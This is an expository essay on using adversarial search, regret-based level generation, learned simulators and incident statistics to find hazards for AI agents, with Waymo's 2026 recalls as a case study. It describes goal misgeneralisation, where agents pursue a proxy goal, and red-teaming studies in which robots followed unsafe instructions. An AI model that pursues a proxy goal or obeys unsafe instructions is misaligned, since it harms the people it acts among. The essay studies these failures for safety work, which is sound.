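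The effort an attack takes matters less for accidents, because they happen without anyone searching for weaknesses. The risk of accidents depends on how often the remaining failures come up by chance, which a new adversary's win rate doesn't measure. Go players had used KataGo for about three years when Wang and colleagues published their attack, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. A weakness that takes thousands of GPU-days to find may almost never cause an accident. But it may also lie in a kind of situation that is rare in training and common in use, where it can be triggered without an adversary.

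## Can the search find hazards that the training distribution left out?

An agent in use may often face a situation that could not occur in training. Reweighting and replaying training levels can't produce that situation, even if the simulator can represent it, so a search has to build new levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how well such searches work on agents that learn the wrong goal because the levels that would correct them are rare or missing.

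### The mouse that goes to the corner

In their main example, a mouse earns a point for finding the cheese in a maze. In nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the mouse can earn almost the full reward by always going there. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still navigates the maze competently, but it heads for the corner. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Christiano was mainly worried about failures of this kind.

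Reaching the cheese is the *true goal*, and reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, so training on them never penalises a mouse for seeking the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal gets a true return more than a constant C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

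### Two theorems

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use, and suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds the exact optimum, so assume it stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α ≤ ε, this policy may be one that pursues the proxy goal everywhere, with a true return in use of

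$$V_{\text{use}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{use}}(\pi') - \beta C$$

A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If one maze in 1,000 is distinguishing and training stops within 0.001 of the best average, training can end with a corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner during deployment, then β = 1 and the mouse loses more than C per episode. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which of the many near-optimal policies the network tends to learn.

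The other theorem concerns training that minimises the maximum regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

$$V_{\text{use}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{use}}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

for every distribution over the levels that the simulator can express. The share α doesn't appear, so the result holds even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy is then the best on every level and has zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of the lowest maximum regret has a regret of at most ε on any level or mixture of levels.

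This guarantee depends on the adversary finding the levels with the highest regret, and the bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. The bound also loosens if the agent can't see which level it is in, because the lowest achievable regret may then be well above zero, as in the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks in small grid mazes. In the third, the agent earns a point for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed before the agent learned the true goal.

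| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake | 10% |

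With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy goal and badly on the true goal, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal.

The researchers compared randomisation with robust level replay and ACCEL, which store levels with high regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all versions of these methods learned the true goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a much smaller share. When given the exact regret of each level, ACCEL learned the true goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. A training run in the cheese tasks draws roughly 1.6 million new mazes, so only about 16 would have been distinguishing at that lowest share. ACCEL can store such a maze and make many altered copies of it, while randomisation uses it only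 once.

Training for longer is only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task, randomisation gradually recovered at a share of 0.1 percent when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At smaller shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The thresholds in the table are specific to these tasks. In the dish task, the agent's observations included the position of the dish six times and that of the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the observations included each position once, even randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. When the researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, some of the regret-based agents failed to reach it in certain positions.

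The result depended on using regret as the adversary's objective. When the researchers had the adversary minimise the agent's return instead, about 80 percent of the mazes it stored in the corner task had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with 18 percent of ordinary training mazes. The agents then did badly even on ordinary levels.

### When the share is zero

Level replay failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, because it never had one to store. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits could move the walls and the mouse but not the cheese.

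The researchers then gave ACCEL a different set of edits. It made 12 edits to each level, and the last one moved the cheese to a random position. In the keys-and-chests task, the last edit made either the keys or the chests scarce. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralisation, even though the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

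A search can find hazards that the training distribution left out, if its edits can reach them. Once someone had decided that the cheese could move, the search could reveal that the agent had learned to go to the corner, without anyone having to guess this beforehand. This helps because it is usually easier to list the features of an environment that could vary than to predict which coincidence an agent will rely on. The search will still miss hazards that depend on a feature nobody thought to vary.

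The new levels don't have to match the conditions of use exactly. In another experiment, the cheese in the rare training mazes was always in a small region around the corner, but in the test mazes it could be anywhere. The regret-based methods learned the true goal in some of these cases, while randomisation did badly whatever the size of the region.

### When estimated regret misleads the search

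ACCEL did worse than plain randomisation in the keys-and-chests task when it had to estimate regret. The estimate was the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average return on that level. This estimate works only if the agent sometimes does well by luck, which is unlikely when the maze has only three chests.

Suppose an agent could earn almost 3 points on such a level, but it wastes so much time collecting keys that it has never earned more than 1 and now always earns 1. Its true regret is almost 2, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary has no incentive to choose the level. In the experiment, the adversary chose distinguishing levels no more often than random sampling would have. ACCEL probably worsened the problem by copying the wrong levels too.

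Exact regret solved the problem, but the researchers could compute it only because the mazes were simple. Their program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests on each level, which nobody can do for a car in traffic. The newer estimate by Mead and colleagues worked better in mazes with a locked door, which pose a similar problem, but it can still overlook a hazard that the agent has never survived.

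### When the reward is wrong

Both theorems assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in these unusual cases. Suppose a programmer noticed that the cheese was always in the corner and wrote a reward for reaching the corner. Moving the cheese would then create no regret, so the search would not favour mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The same problem arises with any harm that the simulator doesn't penalise. If a household robot loses no points for scalding someone, a search for high regret won't reveal that it does so.

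Even with a correct reward, high regret doesn't necessarily mean danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing an agent with the best possible performance can't separate a disappointing result from a catastrophic one. Suppose an agent scores 40 on a level where the best possible score is 100, and −40 on a level where the best is 10. If both levels would score 0 without the agent, it does good on the first and harm on the second. But its regret is 60 on the first and 50 on the second, so the adversary picks the first level, where the agent does good.

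Marklund and colleagues propose comparing the outcome of deploying an agent with what would have happened without it. An outcome worse than this baseline counts as harmful. They measure the severity of the harm against a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer the outcome's value is to that point, the worse the catastrophe. They intend this definition for theoretical work, not as a training method, but it suggests that a search for hazards needs to measure harm as well as regret.

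### Environments written by language models

ACCEL's edits can change only the features a programmer has exposed. A language model that writes levels as code can change much more. In the survival game used by Mitsides and colleagues, the model's programs could change the terrain, the monsters, the formulas for combat damage and the conditions for reaching deeper floors. They could also start the agent with equipment it would normally have to make. The model could therefore create situations that cannot occur in the ordinary game.

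Most of the benefit came from letting the model write whole levels. The agent's average return in the ordinary game was 48.6 with the full method and 41.6 without generated levels. It was 42.8 when the model could choose only the goal of each level, and 41.1 when the model could write whole levels but received no information about the agent's progress.

The experiments don't show that the model discovered hazards its designers had overlooked. The agents learned to defeat late-game enemies in 11 to 15 percent of episodes, but those enemies are part of the standard game. Mitsides and colleagues checked whether the code ran and how well the agent did, but neither check would reveal whether a level contained an unlisted hazard. They also note that the fixed game engine prevents the model from adding entirely new mechanics or physical laws.

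*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a user's description of a traffic scene into a program for a simulator. It first uses reinforcement learning to train another vehicle to behave dangerously, then freezes that vehicle's policy and trains the main car to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement in obstacle avoidance.

PCASim's designers chose its dangerous behaviours, which include sudden braking, tailgating, unsafe lane changes and speeding. The main evaluation scored the generated scenes on qualities such as whether the code ran and how faithfully it matched the description. This suits a tool that generates scenes on request, but a high score mostly shows that the model reproduced what the user already had in mind.

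### Red teams for robots

A *red team* is a group or program that looks for ways to make a system fail. Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) propose one for household robots in *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*. They argue that teaching a robot to avoid a known hazard is easier than discovering all the hazards it should avoid.

The proposed game takes place in a simulated copy of the home. The red team arranges a sequence of events, such as a robot action followed by a human movement, and scores a point if the simulation ends in an accident. A *blue team* then adds a safety rule to prevent it, and the red team looks for a way around the new rule. Either team can be a person or an AI system. The game can stop when the red team finds no more accidents, but a stronger or separately trained adversary may still find some, as the experiments with Go programs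 showed.

Such a game could find combinations that nobody had listed. In one of the paper's examples, a robot puts a cup on a table, which is usually safe. But the cup may fall if the robot slightly misjudges where the edge is, the surface is slippery and someone bumps the table. The red team can't invent new objects, though, and someone has to define which simulation states count as hazardous. So the red team could find new ways for a cup to break, but it would score nothing for a kind of harm missing from the definition.

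Dorofeev and colleagues have not yet run the game. In their only experiment, they trained an image classifier to recognise when a can was too close to the edge of a table, a hazard they chose themselves. When the classifier labelled an image unsafe, it was right 99 percent of the time, but it missed 31 percent of the unsafe images.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to write varied instructions that make robots fail. Some robots followed unsafe instructions, and some behaved unsafely even when the instruction was neutral. The neutral cases are more interesting here because a designer listing dangerous commands would probably have left them out. But the method searches over instructions, not physical conditions, and the researchers used it to audit robots, not to train them.

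*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) adds hazards to scenes from real robot recordings. One AI model looks at an image and writes instructions for adding a hazard, another edits the image, and a third generates a video of what happens next. For indirect harm, the first model has to choose among fire, electricity, water and falls. The water category, for example, covers turning on a tap when the sink is already full. The model may come up with a specific case that the researchers hadn't thought of, but only within the categories they chose in advance.

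In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), people and a robot first explore what could happen according to their shared model of the environment, then challenge its assumptions and revise it. The revision can add states and actions that a search within the old model would never have reached, but only if a participant notices that something is missing.

### Learned simulators

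A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. It can replace a simulator in which every object has to be programmed by hand. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recordings of Procgen games, then trained agents entirely inside it. They used prioritised level replay to choose each imagined episode's length and the recorded moment it started from. The agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained with earlier methods.

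These results measure general skill at the games, so it is unclear whether the method would find new hazards. Every imagined episode starts from a recorded moment, and the world model learned what happens next from the same recordings. If they contain no accidents of a certain kind, the model may never produce one, or it may produce one that couldn't happen in reality.

Another network, trained on the same recordings, predicts the reward. Its predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, which would violate the assumption behind the regret theorems. Güzel and colleagues trained several reward predictors, whose disagreement can reveal such situations, but they trained the agent on the average prediction. They also scored episodes with a form of positive value loss, which ignores unexpected disasters.

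Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team checked this more directly in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted the video-generating model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as it moved. To look for unsafe behaviour, they generated pairs of a scene and a request, and used a language model to remove unsuitable pairs. Each pair had to contain a hazard and an ambiguity that the robot could resolve only by using both the image and the request. For example, the robot might be asked to pick up "the bottle" when the scene contains several bottles and one is unsafe to handle.

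The team ran the robot's policies in these generated scenes, found potentially unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples of it on physical robots, so at least some of the failures were not artefacts of the video model. The video model also ranked policies accurately when checked against more than 1,600 physical trials of ordinary and altered tasks, although it underestimated how often the policies succeeded.

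This is the best evidence so far that a generative model can produce specific, unscripted hazards that also occur in reality. But people set the criteria for the scenes, and the team used the scenes to test robots, not to train them. Reproducing failures on hardware can't reveal hazards that the video model never generates. It is also practical only for mild hazards, because staging a dangerous scene can endanger the robot and the people around it. That risk is one reason the team turned to generated video.

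## What protects against hazards that the simulator cannot represent?

Every method so far searches a fixed space, made up of the simulator's settings and the adversary's moves. Suppose wildfire smoke might make a car's laser sensor report a solid wall. If the simulator can't represent smoke, every search inside it gives the same results whether or not the sensor has this fault. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, so an engineer who thought there was a 10 percent chance of the fault should still think so after a billion simulated miles. ACCEL did find hazards that made up zero percent of training levels, but only because its edits could produce them.

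Results inside the simulator can still be evidence about hazards outside it if the two have a common cause. If a search turns up dozens of surprises, engineers may reasonably suspect that they also overlooked things when they built the simulator. But the search doesn't test the assumption about the engineers that this inference depends on.

### Coping with effects instead of causes

The best reply is that an agent doesn't need to have met the cause of a problem if it can handle the effect. Pinto and colleagues' idea that modelling errors act like extra forces can be written as

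$$s' = f(s,a) + d,\qquad \lVert d\rVert\le\delta$$

where f(s, a) is the next state that the simulator predicts, s′ is the real one, and d is the difference. An agent that copes with every sequence of differences up to size δ also copes with every cause that produces them, whether that is ice, a burst tyre or something nobody has named.

Some of the earlier experiments support this. The hopper whose adversary pushed only its foot coped better with a heavier torso, and the EPOpt hopper handled torso masses it had never trained on. But the protection weakens quickly beyond δ. Lee and Lee's linked poles seldom fell under a moderate test force but usually fell under one slightly above the training limit. All these tests changed only how a body moves.

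Many road hazards don't change how the car moves. A car that drives between two cones into a closed lane steers and brakes exactly as the simulator predicts, so d is zero. But people may be working in the lane, and practice at resisting pushes doesn't teach a car what cones mean. An adversary that distorts the car's observations comes closer to representing this hazard, because it can hide a cone. But if nothing the car observes indicates the closure, it can reduce the risk only by driving more cautiously everywhere.

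Even when the danger is physical, the agent may learn the wrong response. Training with sudden losses of grip might help a car that has started to float in deep water, but the car should have stopped before reaching the water. The reply therefore works for modest physical disturbances that the agent has to withstand, but not for hazards that it has to recognise and avoid.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

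The car industry's standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as an object detector mistaking one thing for another. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the standard's four categories: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Engineers try to find unknown hazards, then change the system to make them safe.

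For hazards the simulator can represent, adversarial search can help with the first step and training with the second. But engineers may know about hazards they can't simulate, such as flooded roads when the simulator has no way to model water. A simulator may also be able to represent a dangerous combination of settings that no search has found yet.

Under the standard, developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

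Some situations will always be untested. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that the human driver deals with them in an ordinary car, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. Adee calls complete ignorance of this kind *ontological uncertainty* and argues that developers can never disregard it when a car drives on open roads.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive if there are very many rare ones. Suppose 1,000 events each cause trouble once in 100 million miles. Together they cause trouble once every 100,000 miles, but finding and fixing one removes only a thousandth of the problem.

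### Estimating how many incidents will be new

Engineers can estimate how common unseen hazards are without knowing what they are. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. If a record of n incidents contains f₁ types that occur exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident is of a new type is

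$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 500 incidents include 40 types seen exactly once, about 40/500, or 8 percent, of further incidents will be of a new type.

To see why, take one incident out of the record at random. Its type is missing from the other 499 only if it was one of the 40 that occurred once, which has a probability of 8 percent. The next incident should be about as likely to be new to the whole record. More formally, if type i has probability p_i, then

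$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[M]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

where M is the true total probability of the unseen types. The two sums differ only in the exponent, and the difference is never more than 1/n, or 0.2 percentage points here.

Unlike a search in the simulator, this estimate uses real-world incidents, so it includes hazards that the simulator can't represent. Combined with a fleet's incident rate, it also gives the average distance between new types of incident. If a fleet has one incident every 100,000 miles and 8 percent are of a new type, it will encounter a new type about every 1.25 million miles, at least at first.

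A related method is based on the coupon collector's problem. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary category with a chosen probability and calculates how many recorded scenes it would take to see every category, including that one. A data set of this size contains, with a given confidence, every category more common than the imaginary one. But rarer categories can together make up a sizable share of incidents. After 500 incidents, any particular type that makes up more than 0.6 percent of incidents has probably appeared, yet the missing types together may still account for 8 percent.

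### When the Good-Turing estimate fails

The estimate is noisy even under ideal conditions. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 500 incidents, that is an error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is large compared with 8 points. When the true share is tiny, an estimate can be close in percentage points and still be wrong by a large factor. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the relative error may never shrink to zero, although it does for certain distributions with many rare types.

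Estimates of how much a sample has missed are less reliable when the sample is small. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) grouped 15 answers from a language model by meaning and got six groups, three of which contained a single answer. Those three answers out of 15 gave a 20 percent estimate of the chance that the next answer would have a new meaning, close to the 21 percent they took as the true value. One more single answer would have raised the estimate to 27 percent. They propose moving the estimate towards 50 percent when much of the sample consists of types seen only once.

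The rule also assumes that incidents are independent. If a road closure confuses five cars on the same day, the record contains five incidents of one type, although they may all have come from a single unusual situation. If every new hazard arrived in such a cluster, no type would occur exactly once, and the estimate would be zero even though new hazards kept appearing. Counting each cluster as one incident reduces this problem.

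Future incidents must also come from the same distribution as past ones. A software update, a new city or the start of freeway service changes that distribution, so a record of incidents on city streets gives little idea of what will be new on freeways.

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) analysed 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. Classifying the recordings by activity gave 14 types, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings belonged to types with too little data. Likewise, an engineer who classifies mishaps by exact location and weather will have far more types left to see than one who calls every mishap a "perception error".

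The estimate also ignores severity, but engineers can apply it to serious incidents alone by counting only the serious types that occurred once. If there were 5 of these among the 500 incidents, about 1 percent of further incidents would be serious and of a new type. Neither version accounts for failures that nobody notices, because they are never recorded.

### Waymo's simulator and the flooded road

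Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has an unusually flexible simulator and a long record of offering rides to the public. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduced the simulator, a generative one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The simulator produces matching camera images and *lidar* data (distance measurements made with lasers). Engineers can change the road layout, the weather or the behaviour of other road users, and can generate a whole new scene by describing it in words.

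Because its training included videos from outside the company's own drives, this simulator can generate hazards, such as a tornado or an elephant, that one trained only on those drives may be unable to produce. But someone still has to request the tornado, and a convincing picture doesn't guarantee that the simulated car behaves as a real one would in high wind.

One of the February demonstrations showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

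The simulator could therefore represent floods, and the car's sensors detected this one, but the decision to continue was wrong. The incident shows that being able to generate a hazard in simulation doesn't by itself protect against it. It doesn't show that training on floods failed, because the announcement includes no results from such training and the demonstration showed a residential street, not a faster road.

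### Closed lanes and the freeway suspension

Waymo's trouble with construction zones lasted much longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

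Waymo suspended freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and resumed on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on purpose.

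California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles, but it still had no final remedy by November 30. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

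### Were these failures unforeseen?

Floods and closed lanes had both been foreseen as kinds of hazard. Human drivers learn about both, and Waymo had simulated one of them. By November, Waymo had also already issued a recall over closed lanes. In ISO 21448's terms, closed lanes were a known hazard, and the change meant to make them safe was not enough.

Waymo's failures around school buses follow the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software late that year. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*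 (2026).

The second November recall is a less clear case. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Engineers had certainly thought about hand signals, but may not have considered what the car should do if it loses sight of an officer who has just given one.

The mechanism of the May incidents may have been unexpected too. Engineers knew that cars must avoid both closed lanes and other freeway hazards, but they may not have known that avoiding those other hazards could push a car into a closed lane. So whether a failure counts as unforeseen depends on how finely one describes it, just as a Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely its types are defined. An adversarial search could also find such combinations if the simulator includes cones, officers and obstructions.

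Waymo's recall filings show that foreseen hazards caused serious trouble well after the company had a simulator that could depict a car-sized tumbleweed. The filings can't show how much of Waymo's remaining risk comes from hazards that nobody thought of, because recalls are a biased sample of failures. A company is more likely to issue a recall when it sees a recognisable pattern, and a strange one-off failure may never lead to one.

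### What a good crash record covers

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The cars drove those miles on real roads, so the figure reflects every hazard they met, including any that a simulator could not represent. For overall injury risk in the conditions those cars met, this is much stronger evidence than any simulated test.

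The driving record is weaker evidence about very rare disasters. If a certain kind of accident never happened in 270 million miles, the 3/n rule puts its rate below about one in 90 million miles with 95 percent confidence. That is close to human drivers' rate for all fatal crashes, so even a record this long can't rule out a new kind of fatal accident that happens about as often as all of those crashes combined. The figure also leaves out the closed-lane incidents because nobody was hurt, although a car moving at speed among road workers could easily have killed someone.

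### Detecting unfamiliar situations

*Out-of-distribution detection* may flag a hazard as unfamiliar even if training can't cover it. It scores each input by how unusual it is compared with the training data. Pal and colleagues describe scores based on the network's confidence or on the input's distance from known examples in the network's internal representation. Unlike Good-Turing, which estimates how often new situations will arise, a detector is meant to identify them as they happen.

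False alarms are a serious difficulty. Suppose a detector checks the scene once a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. A car that drives ten hours a day makes 36,000 checks and gets three or four false alarms daily. If a dangerous unfamiliar situation occurs once in 10 million seconds, the detector gives about 1,000 false alarms for each such situation. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the car will miss more of the dangerous situations.

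How unusual a scene looks is also an unreliable sign of how dangerous it is. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, another of Waymo's demonstrations, is very unusual but can be treated like any other pedestrian. A closed lane with widely spaced cones may look much like an open one. Detecting a danger also helps little if the car has no suitable response, as with the flooded road.

### Stopping safely

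Stopping is a useful response because it doesn't require the car to identify the hazard. It would have worked at the edge of the flood. But a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard, and a car already among road workers may have no safe place to stop. The agent therefore needs to act early, while it still has safe options, even though the evidence of danger is weakest then. Waymo's June update makes a reasonable compromise by slowing the car when there might be a construction zone.

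A separate program can also check the agent's decisions. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes a validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks unsafe ones. This can catch the driving program's mistakes whatever their cause. But if both programs miss the cones that close a lane, the validation layer won't block a path into it, because the path is within physical limits and would be legal if the lane were open.

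A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where faster roads might flood. It could do this within hours, before it had a software fix. The freeway suspension works the same way. These restrictions are effective, but they reduce service and depend on a person knowing which conditions to exclude.

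### Asking for help

Another option is to call a person. Waymo's July recall remedy made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a freeway construction zone.

In theory, the agent should ask whenever the expected harm of acting alone exceeds the cost of asking. If p is the chance that acting alone causes a catastrophe that a helper would prevent, C is the harm and c is the cost of a call, it should ask when

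$$pC>c$$

If a crash is a million times as bad as a call for help, the agent should ask for help whenever the probability of a crash is above one in a million. We can't expect an agent to estimate such a small probability in a situation unlike any in its training.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that aims to avoid catastrophe in every round, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances in each round. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance each time has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must keep asking for help in a constant fraction of rounds or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is because advice about one trap doesn't help with the next if any situation may contain a new trap unrelated to earlier ones.

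They also proved that if the agent can apply advice to similar situations, and the helper's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk approaches zero. The agent has to judge similarity by the right features. A car that gives too little weight to cones may treat an open lane and a closed lane as similar, and would then apply the advice for one to the other without asking.

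Remote help often arrives too late unless the car has already slowed down, because a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. Many cars may also call for help at once. For example, a storm can flood many roads in a city, leaving the remote staff with less time for each car.

### Turning road failures into training levels

After a failure on the road, engineers can recreate it in the simulator and train on it. Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to look for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week. The world model can then replay a recorded drive along a different route or in different weather. It can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulated camera and lidar data, so a company can learn from situations its own cars have never been in.

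The most direct way to deal with a hazard that the simulator cannot represent is to extend the simulator so that it can. Level replay and editing can then build on the new scenario. If the first flood happened on one straight road, a search can add bends, darkness and a car following too closely.

The variations may still miss the next version of the problem. After KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the ring attack, it still lost to other kinds of ring. Waymo updated its software after 13 construction-zone events in April and May, and 11 closed-lane incidents followed in October and November. The later incidents show that the update didn't cover every kind of lane closure, but we can't tell whether it lowered the rate without knowing the number of freeway miles in each period.

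Learning from failures also requires a first failure, which may cause harm. The car that drove into the flood was empty, and the cars that entered closed lanes hit nobody. But if a hazard kills someone the first time it appears, a new training level based on it can protect only people who encounter the hazard later.
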